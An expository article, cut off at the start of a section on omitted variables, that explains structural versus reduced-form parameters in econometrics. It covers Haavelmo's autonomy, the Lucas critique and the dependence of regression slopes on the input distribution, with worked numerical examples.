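# Structural and reduced-form parameters in statistics and machine learning: why learned parameters depend on the data

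## Two kinds of parameter

Econometricians, who fit statistical models to economic data, distinguish structural parameters from reduced-form parameters. A *structural parameter* is a number in an equation that describes a mechanism, such as how much less coffee people buy when its price rises by a dollar. It keeps its value under a stated class of changes to the rest of the system. A *reduced-form parameter*, in the strict sense, is a coefficient obtained by solving the structural equations for their outcomes. It combines structural parameters, so it usually changes when one of them does.

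*Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) traces the idea of a structural parameter to the Cowles Commission, a research group at the University of Chicago from 1939 to 1955. Its members wanted to predict the effects of policies that no government had yet tried. Machine learning also raises the question of whether parameters are structural. Its models can have billions of parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts well, and it is far from obvious that any one of them describes a mechanism or would keep its value on other data.

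### Parameters and estimates

A parameter is a number that belongs to a model or to a probability distribution. In *Of the Identification of Parameters* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi defines it generally as a function of a probability distribution. Examples include the mean of a distribution and the size of a causal influence in a causal model. The *population* is the distribution that observations come from, the *sample* is the observations in hand, and an *estimate* is a guess at the parameter computed from the sample. For example, average weekly spending on coffee across all households in a city is a parameter, and the average across 500 surveyed households is an estimate of it. Another 500 households would give a slightly different estimate.

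A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for a change in the population. If half the city's cafés close, the parameter itself changes, and even an exact measurement from before the closures gives only the old value. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) split inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the parameters of their joint distribution, and the second goes from that distribution to the parameters of the equations that describe economic behaviour. To set sampling error aside and study the second step alone, Koopmans imagined an unlimited supply of observations.

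The most familiar parameter in applied work is the *regression coefficient*. A linear regression predicts an outcome Y from a variable X with the line α + βX. The coefficient β is the line's slope, the difference in predicted Y that goes with a one-unit difference in X. The usual method, least squares, picks the α and β that minimize the average squared prediction error. The value it gives on the whole population is a *predictive parameter*, the value that predicts best on that particular distribution, and the value it gives on a sample is an estimate of that parameter.

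Nobody can tell from the number alone whether it describes a mechanism. Canen and Ramsay (2023), in *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, take a regression of a party's vote share (in logarithms) on some characteristic of the district, such as average education. They find five readings of β in the political science literature:

- the slope of the best-fitting line
- the proportional response of the vote to the characteristic
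- the average effect of a policy that raised the characteristic
- the preferences of voters who have it
- the effect of a policy that somebody might introduce

Each reading assumes a different model of how the votes came about. The estimate is the same under all of them, so we cannot use the regression output to choose between them.

### A market in two equations

A small market shows where the two kinds of parameter come from. Koopmans used a very similar example, in which consumers' income shifts demand and rainfall shifts supply. Let p be the price of a crate of fruit in dollars and q the number of crates. Let y be buyers' income and w the growers' wage costs, each as a deviation from its usual level.

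Demand: q = 60 − 2p + y

Supply: q = p − w

Each extra dollar in price makes buyers want two fewer crates and growers offer one more. Koopmans calls equations like these *structural equations*, a term he also applies to legal rules, technological relationships and accounting identities. The numbers in these equations (60, −2 and 1 for the buyers, 1 and −1 for the growers) are the structural parameters. Price and quantity are *endogenous* variables because the model explains them. Income and wage costs are *exogenous*, meaning that their values come from outside the system and the market does not affect them.

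The market settles at the price where buyers want exactly what growers offer, so 60 − 2p + y = p − w. Collecting terms gives 3p = 60 + y + w. Dividing by 3 gives the price, and putting that price back into the supply equation gives the quantity:

p = 20 + y/3 + w/3

q = 20 + y/3 − 2w/3

These two equations are the reduced form, and their six numbers are the reduced-form parameters. Each equation has one endogenous variable on the left and only exogenous variables on the right. The denominator 3 in every fraction is the sum of the buyers' responsiveness to price, 2, and the growers', 1. If we call the buyers' responsiveness b and the growers' c, the effect of income on price is 1/(b + c), and the effect of wage costs on quantity is −b/(b + c). So even a coefficient that seems to concern only income and price depends on how both buyers and growers respond to price.

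In real data, demand and supply each shift for reasons that nobody records, so econometricians add a *disturbance* to each structural equation to represent these shifts. Haile (2021) stresses in *Structural vs. Reduced Form* that solving the system mixes these disturbances too, so the error in the price equation contains shocks to both demand and costs.

Now suppose the growers invest in cold storage and come to respond twice as strongly to price, so that supply becomes q = 2p − w. The buyers are the same people with the same habits. Solving again, 4p = 60 + y + w, and therefore:

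p = 15 + y/4 + w/4

q = 30 + y/2 − w/2

All six reduced-form numbers have changed, although only one structural number did. The demand slope is still −2 because the example assumes that buyers respond to price as they did before. If cold storage had also made the fruit fresher, demand could have changed as well, and the slope might no longer be −2.

### Forecasting a price and fixing one

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes the economist Zvi Griliches on the three purposes of econometrics: structural analysis, forecasting and policy evaluation. These purposes do not all require the same kind of parameter.

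The reduced form is enough for a forecast under unchanged conditions. If income next season is 6 above its usual level and wage costs are 3 above theirs, the price in the original market will be 20 + 2 + 1 = 23 and the quantity 20 + 2 − 2 = 20. A forecaster who had fitted the two reduced-form equations to past seasons could produce both figures without knowing either slope. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* makes the general point that reduced-form relations are predictors of the endogenous variables just as they stand. Once the cold storage is in place, however, the same income and wage costs lead to a price of 17.25 and a quantity of 31.5, while the old equations still predict 23 and 20.

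Suppose the government fixes the price at 26 dollars in the original market, with income and wage costs still at 6 and 3. The reduced-form equations for price and quantity both fail, because the price no longer adjusts until the market clears. The demand equation still holds. Buyers want 60 − 52 + 6 = 14 crates, six fewer than at a price of 23, because the slope of demand is −2 and the price is three dollars higher. Growers offer 26 − 3 = 23 crates, so nine go unsold. This calculation requires the structural slopes, and recovering them from data on a market that always clears requires further assumptions.

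*Setting* the price at 26 also differs from *observing* a price of 26. Without intervention, the market can reach that price because income has risen to 15, in which case 23 crates are sold, or because wage costs have risen to 12, in which case only 14 are sold. The average sales across past seasons with a price of 26 therefore depend on how often each kind of season occurred. For the same reason, a regression of quantity on price need not give the demand slope.

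*Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1995) compares the effect of setting a price with that of observing it, using a model of the coffee market with random disturbances. The average price is $5 and average demand is 10 units. If an authority sets the price at $7, expected demand falls by 3.6 units to 6.4, because the demand slope is −1.8 and the price has risen by two dollars. If the price is instead observed to be $7, expected demand is 9.66 units. Expected demand is higher in this case because strong demand is partly what raises the market price, so a high observed price is evidence of strong demand, while a price set by an authority is not.

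Economists saw the difference early. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), Guido Imbens quotes a 1930 paper by Jan Tinbergen, who used one symbol for "any imaginable price", at which one can ask what people would buy and sell, and another for the actual price the market produces. *Labour by Design* (2022) finds the same distinction in Trygve Haavelmo's 1943 work on interpreting data on income and consumption. Imbens notes that later textbooks kept only the notation for observed values and lost some of the clarity.

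Heckman concludes from the market case that, as long as the market clears, the question of how price affects the quantity traded has no answer, because price changes only when some exogenous variable changes it. To make the question answerable, one has to specify whether it concerns the buyers' behaviour or the growers', and imagine a price set by something outside the market, such as a government programme.

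### Reduced-form coefficients as causal effects

Reduced-form parameters, like structural ones, can be causal. A *causal effect* is the difference in an outcome between setting a variable to one value and setting it to another. The −2/3 in the original quantity equation fits this definition, because raising the growers' wage costs by 1 while holding income fixed lowers sales by two thirds of a crate once the market settles.

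The supply equation has a coefficient of −1 on the same variable, and both numbers are right. At a fixed price, growers would supply one crate fewer. But the price rises by a third of a dollar, which leads them to supply a third of a crate more, so the net change is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3. Heckman states the general rule that structural and reduced-form equations can both yield causal parameters, but differ in what is held constant. A minister who is considering a minimum wage for fruit pickers and expects both slopes to stay the same needs the −2/3, because the structural −1 would overstate the loss of sales. According to Haile, a reduced form can answer questions about a hypothetical change as long as the change leaves intact the way exogenous variables and disturbances produce the outcomes. The minister can therefore use it to predict the effect of a higher wage, but not of a price set by decree.

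Randomised experiments provide another example. Suppose a lottery assigns places on a job-training course to some applicants, and some of the winners do not attend. Assignment is exogenous, but attendance is endogenous because people choose whether to attend, and those who do probably differ from those who do not. The difference in average earnings between people with and without a place is the causal effect of being offered one. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, calls estimates of this type both "intention-to-treat" and "reduced-form". This is not the effect of the training itself, but the two effects would be equal if everyone complied, and the structural equation and the reduced form would then be the same.

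Haile points out that "exogenous" has two meanings. A theorist applies it to anything the model takes as given. An econometrician usually also requires the variable to be statistically independent of the unobserved factors that affect the outcome. In Haile's example, a theorist may take the quality of a monopolist's product as given and solve for its price. But if the firm chose that quality knowing its own costs, quality and unobserved costs will be correlated in the data, and the coefficient from a regression of price on quality will mix the effects of both. So a regression on actual data can give a different number from the coefficient in a correctly solved reduced form, even though that coefficient is causal within the theory.

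### Three uses of the term "reduced form"

In the strict sense used above, a reduced form is a structural model solved for its endogenous variables. Macroeconomists still use the term this way. In *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026), a structural model of output, inflation and the interest rate "generates the reduced form". *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) obtains its reduced-form coefficients by multiplying one matrix of structural coefficients by the inverse of another, which is the many-equation version of dividing by 3 in the fruit market.

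Applied economists more often use the terms for styles of research. Reduced-form work identifies an effect "under as few assumptions as possible" (von Gaudecker and Zimmermann, *What is structural estimation?*), whereas structural work aims to estimate the preferences, constraints and beliefs in a model of choice. Whited (2022), in *Integrating Structural and Reduced-Form Methods in Empirical Finance*, describes how Briggs and colleagues did both in a study of Swedish lottery winners. Because winners are drawn at random, a regression can estimate the effect of sudden wealth. A windfall of $150,000 raises the probability of owning stocks in later years by 4%. This reduced-form result did not require a model of household saving. The researchers then fitted such a model to estimate a structural parameter, the one-time cost of entering the stock market. The value that best matched the data was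 more than $31,000 for households that had not owned stocks before. Researchers can use this estimate to predict what would happen if entry became cheaper, which the lottery alone cannot show. The prediction depends on how accurate the model is, however, and even a cost of that size did not fully explain why so few households took part in the stock market.

In its loosest sense, "reduced form" describes any statistical model that relates some variables to others, including a plain linear regression. Whited calls this the more common definition. Balke and Pearl similarly use "reduced-form analysis" to mean predicting a policy's result from the average outcome in past cases where the policy variable happened to have the intended value. Predictive parameters are reduced-form in this loose sense even when there is no structural model to derive them from.

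Whited regards the differences as purely semantic, with no usage right or wrong. Haile thinks most current uses are "either wrong or logically incoherent", and objects to the applied sense in particular. An estimated causal effect is already a feature of some model that the researcher assumes will hold under the change in question, which makes it structural by the old definition. Leaving out mechanisms can't be what defines a reduced form either, since every model leaves some out. Haile's argument seems right, but the applied usage is too well established to ignore. Its drawback is that the same label can cover both the −2/3 from the fruit market, which is the effect of a wage rise, and the slope of a regression of quantity on price, which may not be a causal effect.

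## What makes a parameter structural

Calling a parameter structural means little without specifying which changes should leave it the same. The demand slope of −2 in the fruit market stayed the same when the growers got cold storage and when the government fixed the price. It would probably change if a cheap substitute fruit arrived, because buyers could switch to the substitute when the price rose. The slope is therefore structural with respect to some changes and not others, and the useful question about any parameter is how wide a range of changes leaves it the same.

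### Autonomy

The economist Ragnar Frisch raised this question in *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1938), a memorandum on the equations that Jan Tinbergen had fitted to business-cycle data for the League of Nations. Frisch called the work perhaps the most important advance in the field in recent years, but objected that Tinbergen more or less assumed that curves fitted to data were the same kind of thing as the relations of economic theory.

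Haavelmo, Frisch's former assistant, developed the idea further in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He imagines someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each throttle position. The resulting relation could be very accurate and good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it would not explain how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics describe some parts of the car even when others change. In Haavelmo's terms, these laws have a high degree of *autonomy* and the throttle relation has very little.

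Haavelmo also defined autonomy formally. He considered the class of all structures that the economy could conceivably have, and gave every subclass a size that reflects its importance or credibility. The larger the subclass in which a relation holds, compared with the whole class, the greater its degree of autonomy. Suppose that only three things could happen to the fruit market: the growers change how they respond to price, the buyers change how they respond, or the government fixes the price. The demand equation still holds after the first and third changes, but the reduced-form price equation fails after all three. Haavelmo called a relation derived by combining others *confluent*, and noted that it can never have more autonomy than the relations it came from.

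A confluent relation can even have the wrong sign. In another of Haavelmo's examples, prices rise when banks lend more than people save, and a higher interest rate reduces the excess lending. Suppose that for some years the banks raise the rate whenever lending exceeds saving. Rates and prices will then rise together in the data, and someone who fitted a line to them might conclude that higher rates push prices up. But if a bank cut its rate to bring prices down, prices would rise instead, because the line holds only while the banks keep responding to excess lending by raising the rate.

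Haavelmo argued that a statistician could not have spotted the problem in the data, because another model could imply an equation of exactly the same form that was autonomous. A long record of stability does not establish autonomy either, since a fragile relation can last for decades if the changes that would break it never happen. Haavelmo called the construction of autonomous systems an art, and described autonomy as "highly relative", since any set of relations might follow from a still more basic set. Leonid Hurwicz, a Cowles economist who had read the manuscript, later made this relativity part of the definition. In his account, published in 1962, a system is structural only with respect to a specified set of modifications.

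### Predicting a policy nobody has tried

Jacob Marschak, a former research director of the Cowles Commission, explained in 1953 why policymakers need structural parameters. As Heckman recounts, Marschak's example was a sales tax that no government had yet imposed. If the tax had been in force before, policymakers could look up its effects in past data. For a new tax, they insert the gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive into the structural equations and solve them again. In the original fruit market, with income and wage costs at their usual levels, a tax of three dollars a crate changes the market-clearing condition to 60 − 2(p + 3) = p. Growers then receive 18 dollars a crate, buyers pay 21, and sales fall from 20 crates to 18.

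This works only because a dollar of tax affects buyers the same way as a dollar of price, and past prices have varied. Heckman stresses that structural parameters are not enough without such a link between the new policy and past variation. If a government began setting taxes at random in a country that had never had that kind of uncertainty, the old demand slope would help little.

Marschak also observed that different policy questions require different parameters. Working out how a fixed price affects consumers requires the demand curve but not the supply curve. Some decisions depend only on a ratio of structural parameters, so one doesn't need to know each parameter separately. A parameter that mixes others can therefore still be stable enough for a particular decision.

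### The Lucas critique

By the 1960s governments were using large econometric models to compare policies. The models treated the economy's next state as a function of its present state, the policy variables, random shocks and fixed parameters θ. To evaluate a policy, economists changed the values of the policy variables and left θ alone. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this procedure was invalid because θ depends on policy. People decide how much to spend, invest and produce partly by forecasting. A new policy rule changes what they have to forecast, so sensible people will change how they act. Lucas therefore wrote the parameters as θ(λ), where λ stands for the policy rule. He acknowledged that Marschak and Tinbergen had anticipated much of the criticism.

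A small example shows the mechanism. Let y be output and p the price level, each as a percentage deviation from trend. Producers expand only when prices are higher than they expected:

y(t) = 2 × [p(t) − expected p(t)]

The central bank's policy makes price movements persist to a degree r, apart from an unpredictable shock e:

p(t) = r × p(t−1) + e(t)

People know the rule, so they expect this year's price level to be r × p(t−1). Putting that into the first equation gives:

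y(t) = 2p(t) − 2r × p(t−1)

A regression of output on current and lagged prices will therefore give coefficients of 2 and −2r. When r is 0.9, the lag coefficient is −1.8. If the bank adopts a rule with r = 0.5, the lag coefficient becomes −1.0, although producers respond to surprises exactly as before.

An economist who kept using the old equation could make a large mistake. Suppose the price level was 10% above trend last year and is 5% above it this year. Under the new rule everyone expected this year's level, so output is on trend, but the old equation predicts 2 × 5 − 1.8 × 10 = −8, a severe slump.

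The old equation also implies a trade-off that does not exist. Its two coefficients add up to 0.2, which suggests that holding prices permanently 10% above trend would keep output 2% higher. But once people expect the higher prices, the prices no longer surprise them, and the gain is zero. Lucas's own version uses inflation instead of the price level. Economists of the time read the sum of the coefficients as the long-run trade-off between inflation and output, but Lucas showed that it did not measure the effect of a policy of permanently higher inflation.

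Even the coefficient of 2 is not fully structural. In Lucas's model, each producer sees the price in one market and cannot tell whether it has risen because of demand for that good or because all prices are rising. Only a relative price rise is a reason to produce more. The coefficient is therefore the producer's responsiveness to a relative price rise, multiplied by the share of the variance in price surprises that comes from relative prices. With a responsiveness of 4 and a share of one half, it equals 2. If an erratic policy tripled the variance of surprises in the general price level, the share would fall to a quarter and the coefficient to 1.

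Lucas applied the same reasoning to tax credits for investment. Earlier estimates had assumed that firms believed any credit would be permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to disappear next year has a strong reason to buy its machines now. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, Lucas calculated that a credit that usually lasted one year and returned after an average of five years would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. This calculation assumes that firms understand the rule. Lucas thought that if a government acts without any announced pattern, no existing or conceivable model could predict the response.

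Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts. The forecasts were good because forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting the intercepts after recent errors, which let the models follow drifting parameters. Their accuracy was therefore not evidence that the models could evaluate a new policy.

### Two equations with the same fit

Lucas's conclusion depends on how people behave. Suppose instead that producers ignore policy and follow a fixed habit, responding to this year's price with a coefficient of 2 and to last year's with −1.8. While r is 0.9, the habit equation and the expectations equation give identical predictions and errors, so a regression on any amount of data from that period will support both equally. When r falls to 0.5, the lag coefficient moves to −1.0 if the expectations equation is right and stays at −1.8 if the habit equation is right.

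Thomas Sargent made this point in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, a 1975 working paper published the following year. Beyer and Farmer (2003), in *Identifying the Monetary Transmission Mechanism using Structural Breaks*, quote Sargent's conclusion that evidence from a single estimation period "can never settle things" between the two camps. So even when the old models fit the data well, neither their supporters nor Lucas could use that data to show whether the models were structural.

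### Does the critique matter in practice?

The obvious test is to check whether the fitted coefficients moved after a change of policy. In 1979 the new chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Paul Volcker, sharply tightened monetary policy. Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* describes how Olivier Blanchard (1984) estimated two standard relations on data from before the change, then again with the later years added. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates had shifted, but the *Phillips curve*, which links inflation to unemployment or output, had not, even though it was the best-known target of Lucas's critique.

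Later work didn't settle the matter. Many studies tested for *super exogeneity*, which means that an equation's coefficients stay constant when the process generating its explanatory variables changes. Vansteenberghe (2026) sets out the disagreement about what such tests can show in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*. Jesper Lindé (2001) simulated economies in which policy changes do alter behaviour, and concluded that the super-exogeneity test cannot detect the effect the critique describes in samples of realistic size. Glenn Rudebusch (2005) examined how much policy shifts like those in US history would change the fitted equations of models with forward-looking behaviour. He found the critique to be of "modest empirical importance" and thought it unlikely that weak tests explained the apparent stability.

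Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) tested the models that were supposed to be immune to the Lucas critique. They compared equations that include people's expectations of the future with equations that use only past values, across dates when the Fed's policy rule appeared to change. Some of the forward-looking equations were *less* stable than the backward-looking ones, which also fitted better. This is evidence against taking the critique as a reason to trust a model simply because it contains expectations.

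Some studies do support Lucas. According to Sergi, Thomas Lubik and Paolo Surico (2010) objected that the usual stability tests are unreliable when the variance of the errors changes along with the policy. After accounting for this, they concluded that Lucas's critique was "alive and well". Beyer and Farmer fitted a model of unemployment, inflation and interest rates to US data from 1970 to 1999. The coefficients of a purely statistical version were unstable, but Beyer and Farmer could attribute all of the instability to the Fed's policy rule. Once the equations for unemployment and inflation included expectations, they stayed constant. Their stable coefficients still mixed the effect of unemployment on inflation with the reverse effect, because the policy changes could not separate the two. A central bank choosing a rule did not need them separately, much as Marschak had argued. Since the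 method relies on the policy rule being what changed, it supports invariance only under those particular policy changes.

The clearest case may be the Phillips curve of recent decades. Its fitted slope has flattened, and many economists have asked whether inflation still responds to the state of the economy. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro (2020) argue that the flattening is largely what one should expect from better monetary policy. A stripped-down version of their argument needs only two equations. Let π be inflation, x output relative to its normal level, and u a shock to costs, such as a jump in oil prices:

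π = 0.5x + u

The central bank dislikes both inflation and lost output, and steers demand so that π = −x. It misses this target by an error v, which is unrelated to u. Solving the two equations and regressing inflation on output gives a slope of:

(0.5V − U)/(V + U)

where V is the variance of the bank's errors and U the variance of the cost shocks. If V is ten times U, the fitted slope is about 0.36. If the bank improves until V is only twice U, the slope is zero, and a bank that made no errors would produce a slope of −1. The true slope is 0.5 in every case. A bank that concluded from the flat line that it could let the economy overheat without causing inflation would soon find out otherwise.

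Vansteenberghe treats the flattening as an instance of the critique rather than a test of it, since the slope that a regression could estimate changed when the rule did. But the two equations contain no expectations, so the flattening does not confirm Lucas's particular mechanism. It is closer to the example of Haavelmo's banks, whose habit also determined what the data looked like. The University of Oslo's *Econometrics*, an account of Haavelmo's work, describes the Lucas critique as a special case of the older warning against basing policy on relations with little autonomy. That seems the best way to reconcile the evidence. Fitted relations do fail when policy changes, but expectations are only one reason, and some policy changes are too small for the failure to show.

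### Five claims about one slope

The word "identified" causes part of the confusion. Roughly, a parameter is identified if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Vansteenberghe shows that economists have used the word for five quite different claims. The table applies them to a Phillips-curve slope of 0.3.

| Sense | What the claim means | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
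| Fitted relation | A regression on this sample gives 0.3 | A description of the sample |
| Effect of an identified impulse | A policy shock from outside the equation moved inflation and output in this ratio | A measure of what that intervention did |
| Coefficient within a model | If the model is true, the data allow only 0.3 | "What if" questions inside the model |
| Policy-invariant primitive | The slope would still be 0.3 under a different policy rule | Evaluation of a rule nobody has tried |
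| Set | The data and defensible assumptions allow a range that includes 0.3 | A statement of what remains open |

When a central bank considers a new rule, only a policy-invariant primitive is structural in the sense it needs. According to Vansteenberghe, economists have repeatedly claimed to estimate such primitives but produced parameters that are structural only in a weaker sense. Between 1967 and 1972, for example, economists tested whether inflation has a lasting effect on unemployment by adding up the coefficients on past inflation. Sargent showed in 1971 that the test relied on an assumption about how people form expectations, so the results depended on a model. The example with r = 0.9 has the same flaw, because its coefficients add up to 0.2 even though there is no lasting trade-off. In other cases, a single estimate gave way to a range of possible values. For a parameter that measures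 how slowly firms change their prices, one careful analysis produced a confidence interval with no upper limit.

Vansteenberghe states that data from one regime cannot establish policy invariance, and Sargent's two equations show why. Data from several regimes help only up to a point. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard noted in 1983 that data can refute a claim of invariance under past changes, but that invariance under all changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted". Sometimes even several regimes are not enough. In the standard model that central banks use, inflation stays under control because people believe that the bank would respond forcefully if inflation began to run away. John Cochrane pointed out in 2011 that this belief prevents runaway inflation, so the data never contain the bank's response to it.

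Invariance is still a meaningful idea, because data from one regime can provide evidence about a mechanism. Experiments on how buyers respond to prices, for instance, can make invariance more or less plausible. But extending the result to a new regime requires assuming that the mechanism stays the same there, and more data from the old regime cannot establish that it does.

### How deep are "deep" parameters?

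Lucas's followers tried to avoid the problem by building models from parameters that policy should not affect. In the 1970s economists began to call these "deep" parameters. They describe the technology that firms use and people's preferences, such as how much they value consumption today over consumption next year. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1982 that such parameters would stay the same under any policy rule, even though behaviour would change. Sergi finds the same confidence in central banks' descriptions of their *DSGE models* (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models), which derive the behaviour of the whole economy from the choices of forward-looking households and firms. A Bank of Israel report, for example, describes its model as immune to the critique because it has these foundations.

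The argument relies too much on a parameter's name as evidence that it is stable. Beth Ingram and Eric Leeper objected in 1990 that Kydland and Prescott had chosen their parameter values in a model without policy. If policy affects private decisions, those values are already mixtures that depend on the policies of the time, and they will change when those policies do. Charles Plosser, who helped to develop the approach, made a similar complaint in 2012 about many DSGE models, which treat the obstacles to changing prices as fixed. A firm that changes its prices once a year when inflation is 2% would almost certainly change them more often at 50%.

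Technology also changes on its own. Lucas thought that shifts in production were probably well described by a random walk, a series that drifts without returning to any fixed level. He expected people's willingness to shift work between years to be "reasonably stable", but only over time and across economies at a similar level of development. Like the claim about the slope of demand for fruit, this claim covers a limited class of changes.

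Lucas and Sargent themselves wrote in 1979 that whether a model is structural is an empirical question, not a theoretical one. Heckman concluded in 1999 that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters. He judged the evidence that policy shifts caused coefficients to drift to be mixed at best, whereas the supply shocks of the 1970s had clearly disturbed the fitted relations. Hendry and John Muellbauer complained in 2018 that economists had come to use "structural" for any equation derived from optimising behaviour. They argued that such a derivation does not guarantee invariance, and that equations without one are sometimes invariant.

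Deriving a model from people's choices is still useful, because it shows which changes ought to matter and why. In the price example, it gives a reason to expect the lag coefficient to change with r, which a regression alone does not. But the parameters the model takes as given need the same scrutiny as the coefficients derived from them. For small policy changes, such a model may not be necessary. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) defines an intervention as modest if it does not significantly shift people's beliefs about which policy regime they are in. Such an intervention does not cause the changes in behaviour that worried Lucas, so an equation fitted under the existing regime can still predict its effects. A central bank can therefore use the equation to predict what happens if it moves its interest rate by a little more than usual, but not if it abandons its inflation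 target.

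## Why fitted coefficients change with the data

A fitted coefficient can change even when government policy and people's behaviour stay the same. Common causes are sampling noise, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, variables left out of the regression, outcomes that determine each other, selection into the sample, and methods that penalise large coefficients. More data from the same population reduces only the sampling noise.

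### Sampling noise

The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically falls from the population value. For a regression with one input it is roughly

standard error = s / (σ × √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the outcomes around the line, σ the standard deviation of the input, and n the number of observations. Suppose a researcher regresses households' weekly coffee spending in dollars on their income in tens of thousands of dollars, with s = 10 and σ = 2. A sample of 100 households gives a standard error of 0.5, and a sample of 10,000 gives 0.05.

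According to the formula, surveying households with more widely spread incomes would also increase precision. But that changes the population, and if spending does not rise with income in a straight line, it changes the slope as well.

### A straight line through a curve

Every population has a best-fitting line, whether or not the true relationship is straight. White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, studied what least squares estimates when it is not. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, build on White's work by treating the coefficients as functions of the data distribution. Let P be the joint distribution of an input X and an outcome Y. With a single input, the least-squares slope on the whole population is

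β(P) = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

where the covariance in the numerator measures how far X and Y move together, and the variance in the denominator measures how much X moves. Nothing in this definition requires the line to be true. If we feed in a distribution, we get a number, and the estimate from a sample is the same function applied to the sample.

Let y = x² exactly, with x spread uniformly between a and b. Write x as m + u, where m is the midpoint (a + b)/2 and u = x − m. Then y = m² + 2mu + u². The constant m² has no covariance with u, and neither does u², because u is symmetric around zero. The covariance of x and y is therefore 2m times the variance of u. Dividing by that variance, which is also the variance of x, gives a least-squares slope of 2m, or a + b.

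So the slope is 1 if x runs from 0 to 1, and 3 if it runs from 1 to 2. If x runs from −1 to 1, the slope is zero, although x determines y completely. The slope also depends on how x is distributed within its range. If x stays between 0 and 1 but larger values are more common, with a density of 2x, the slope rises from 1 to 1.2. With a billion observations of x uniform between 0 and 1, the slope would be extremely close to 1 but still of little use for values between 1 and 2. The line fitted between 0 and 1 is off by at most 1/6 in that range, but at x = 2 it predicts about 1.83 when the true value is 4.

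Buja and colleagues show that the best-fitting line depends on where the inputs fall if and only if the average outcome is a nonlinear function of the inputs. In that case, they write, "it is the regressor distribution that affects the parameters" (*regressor* is another word for input). Two studies with the same variables and the same model can then report different slopes without either having made an error.

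Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) describe in *Assumption Lean Regression* how this could mislead someone studying pay. Suppose average income in an industry depends on education along the same curve for men and women. If men and women have different levels of education, a straight-line fit will give them different slopes. Suppose the curve is x², and education scores range from 0 to 1 for women and from 1 to 2 for men. Each unit of education would then seem to add three times as much to men's income as to women's, even though a man and a woman with the same score would have the same expected income.

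One remedy is to fit the right curve. A regression on both x and x² would give coefficients of 0 and 1 on either range. But analysts have to know or discover that curve, and they may not be able to tell from the data. When x runs only from 1 to 1.1, the best line misses the x² curve by less than 0.002, so even modest noise would hide the curvature. The problem is much harder to diagnose with many inputs. Berk and colleagues also warn that trying out transformations and extra variables until the fit looks good can invalidate the standard errors that follow. In psychology the issue often does not come up, because the usual tools are linear models and simple correlations, as Vowels (2020) notes in *Limited Functional Form, Misspecification, and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*.

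### What the slope of a wrong line means

If the true relationship is curved, the slope is no longer the average difference in Y that goes with a one-unit difference in X. *A Note on the Semantics of Linear Regression* (Panjwani, 2024) compares two ways to interpret the slope. An older result, associated with Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger, is that the slope is a weighted average of the curve's steepness at each value of X. The weights depend on how X is distributed and are larger near its mean. For example, the steepness of x² is 2x, and its weighted average on the range from 0 to 1 is 1.

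Panjwani's own proposal starts from the fact that the best line almost always crosses the curve at least twice, so the line's slope is the curve's true average rate of change between two crossing points. For x², the crossings are at about 0.21 and 0.79 on the range from 0 to 1, and at about 1.21 and 1.79 on the range from 1 to 2. Panjwani acknowledges that researchers who do not know the curve can't tell where the crossings are. Both readings connect the slope to a real feature of the curve, but only for the part where the data happened to lie.

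In *Models as Approximations — Part II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) call a coefficient *well specified* if it is invariant to the distribution of the inputs, with the distribution of outcomes at each input value held fixed. The definition applies to one coefficient at a time, so a slope can be well specified even if the noise is uneven or far from normal.

An analyst can check a coefficient against this definition by giving more weight to observations with low values of an input, refitting the regression, and then moving the extra weight step by step towards the high values. A well-specified coefficient will change only through sampling noise. Buja and colleagues tried this on counts of homeless people in 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. In the ordinary regression, the coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was 0.12, which was smaller than its standard error. After reweighting,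 the coefficient was negative when the extra weight was on tracts with low percentages and positive when it was on tracts with high percentages. The ordinary coefficient was near zero because it averaged over these two opposite relationships. However, the check can miss some kinds of misspecification, and it covers only the range of inputs in the data.

### Random inputs add noise of their own

Fitting a line to a curved relationship also makes the estimated slope less certain, even if the outcome contains no noise, because the slope depends on which values of x are sampled. Suppose y = x² again, with x between 0 and 1, and we fit a line to samples of two points. A sample with x at 0.1 and 0.5 gives a slope of 0.6, and one with x at 0.4 and 0.9 gives 1.3. If the relationship were y = 2x, every sample would give a slope of 2.

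Buja and colleagues split the variance of an estimated slope into two parts. One comes from outcomes varying around the curve, and the other from inputs falling on different parts of the curve from sample to sample. The textbook standard error leaves out the second part because it treats the inputs as fixed, and it assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. White's alternative, called the *sandwich estimator* after the shape of its formula, doesn't assume equal noise or a straight-line relationship.

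In the Los Angeles data, the choice of standard error matters a good deal. The coefficient on the percentage of industrial buildings is 0.905, which looks clearly different from zero with the textbook standard error of 0.321 but not with the sandwich estimate of 0.592. For median income, the correction lowers the standard error from 0.187 to 0.108.

Both parts of the variance shrink as the sample grows, so this extra variability is a form of sampling noise. The slope still depends on the input distribution, however large the sample. In *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, Gao and Ding (2026) repeat the statistician David Freedman's warning that a robust standard error does not make the coefficient worth estimating. They add that least squares gives the best linear approximation, but that even the best one may be poor.

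### Omitted variables

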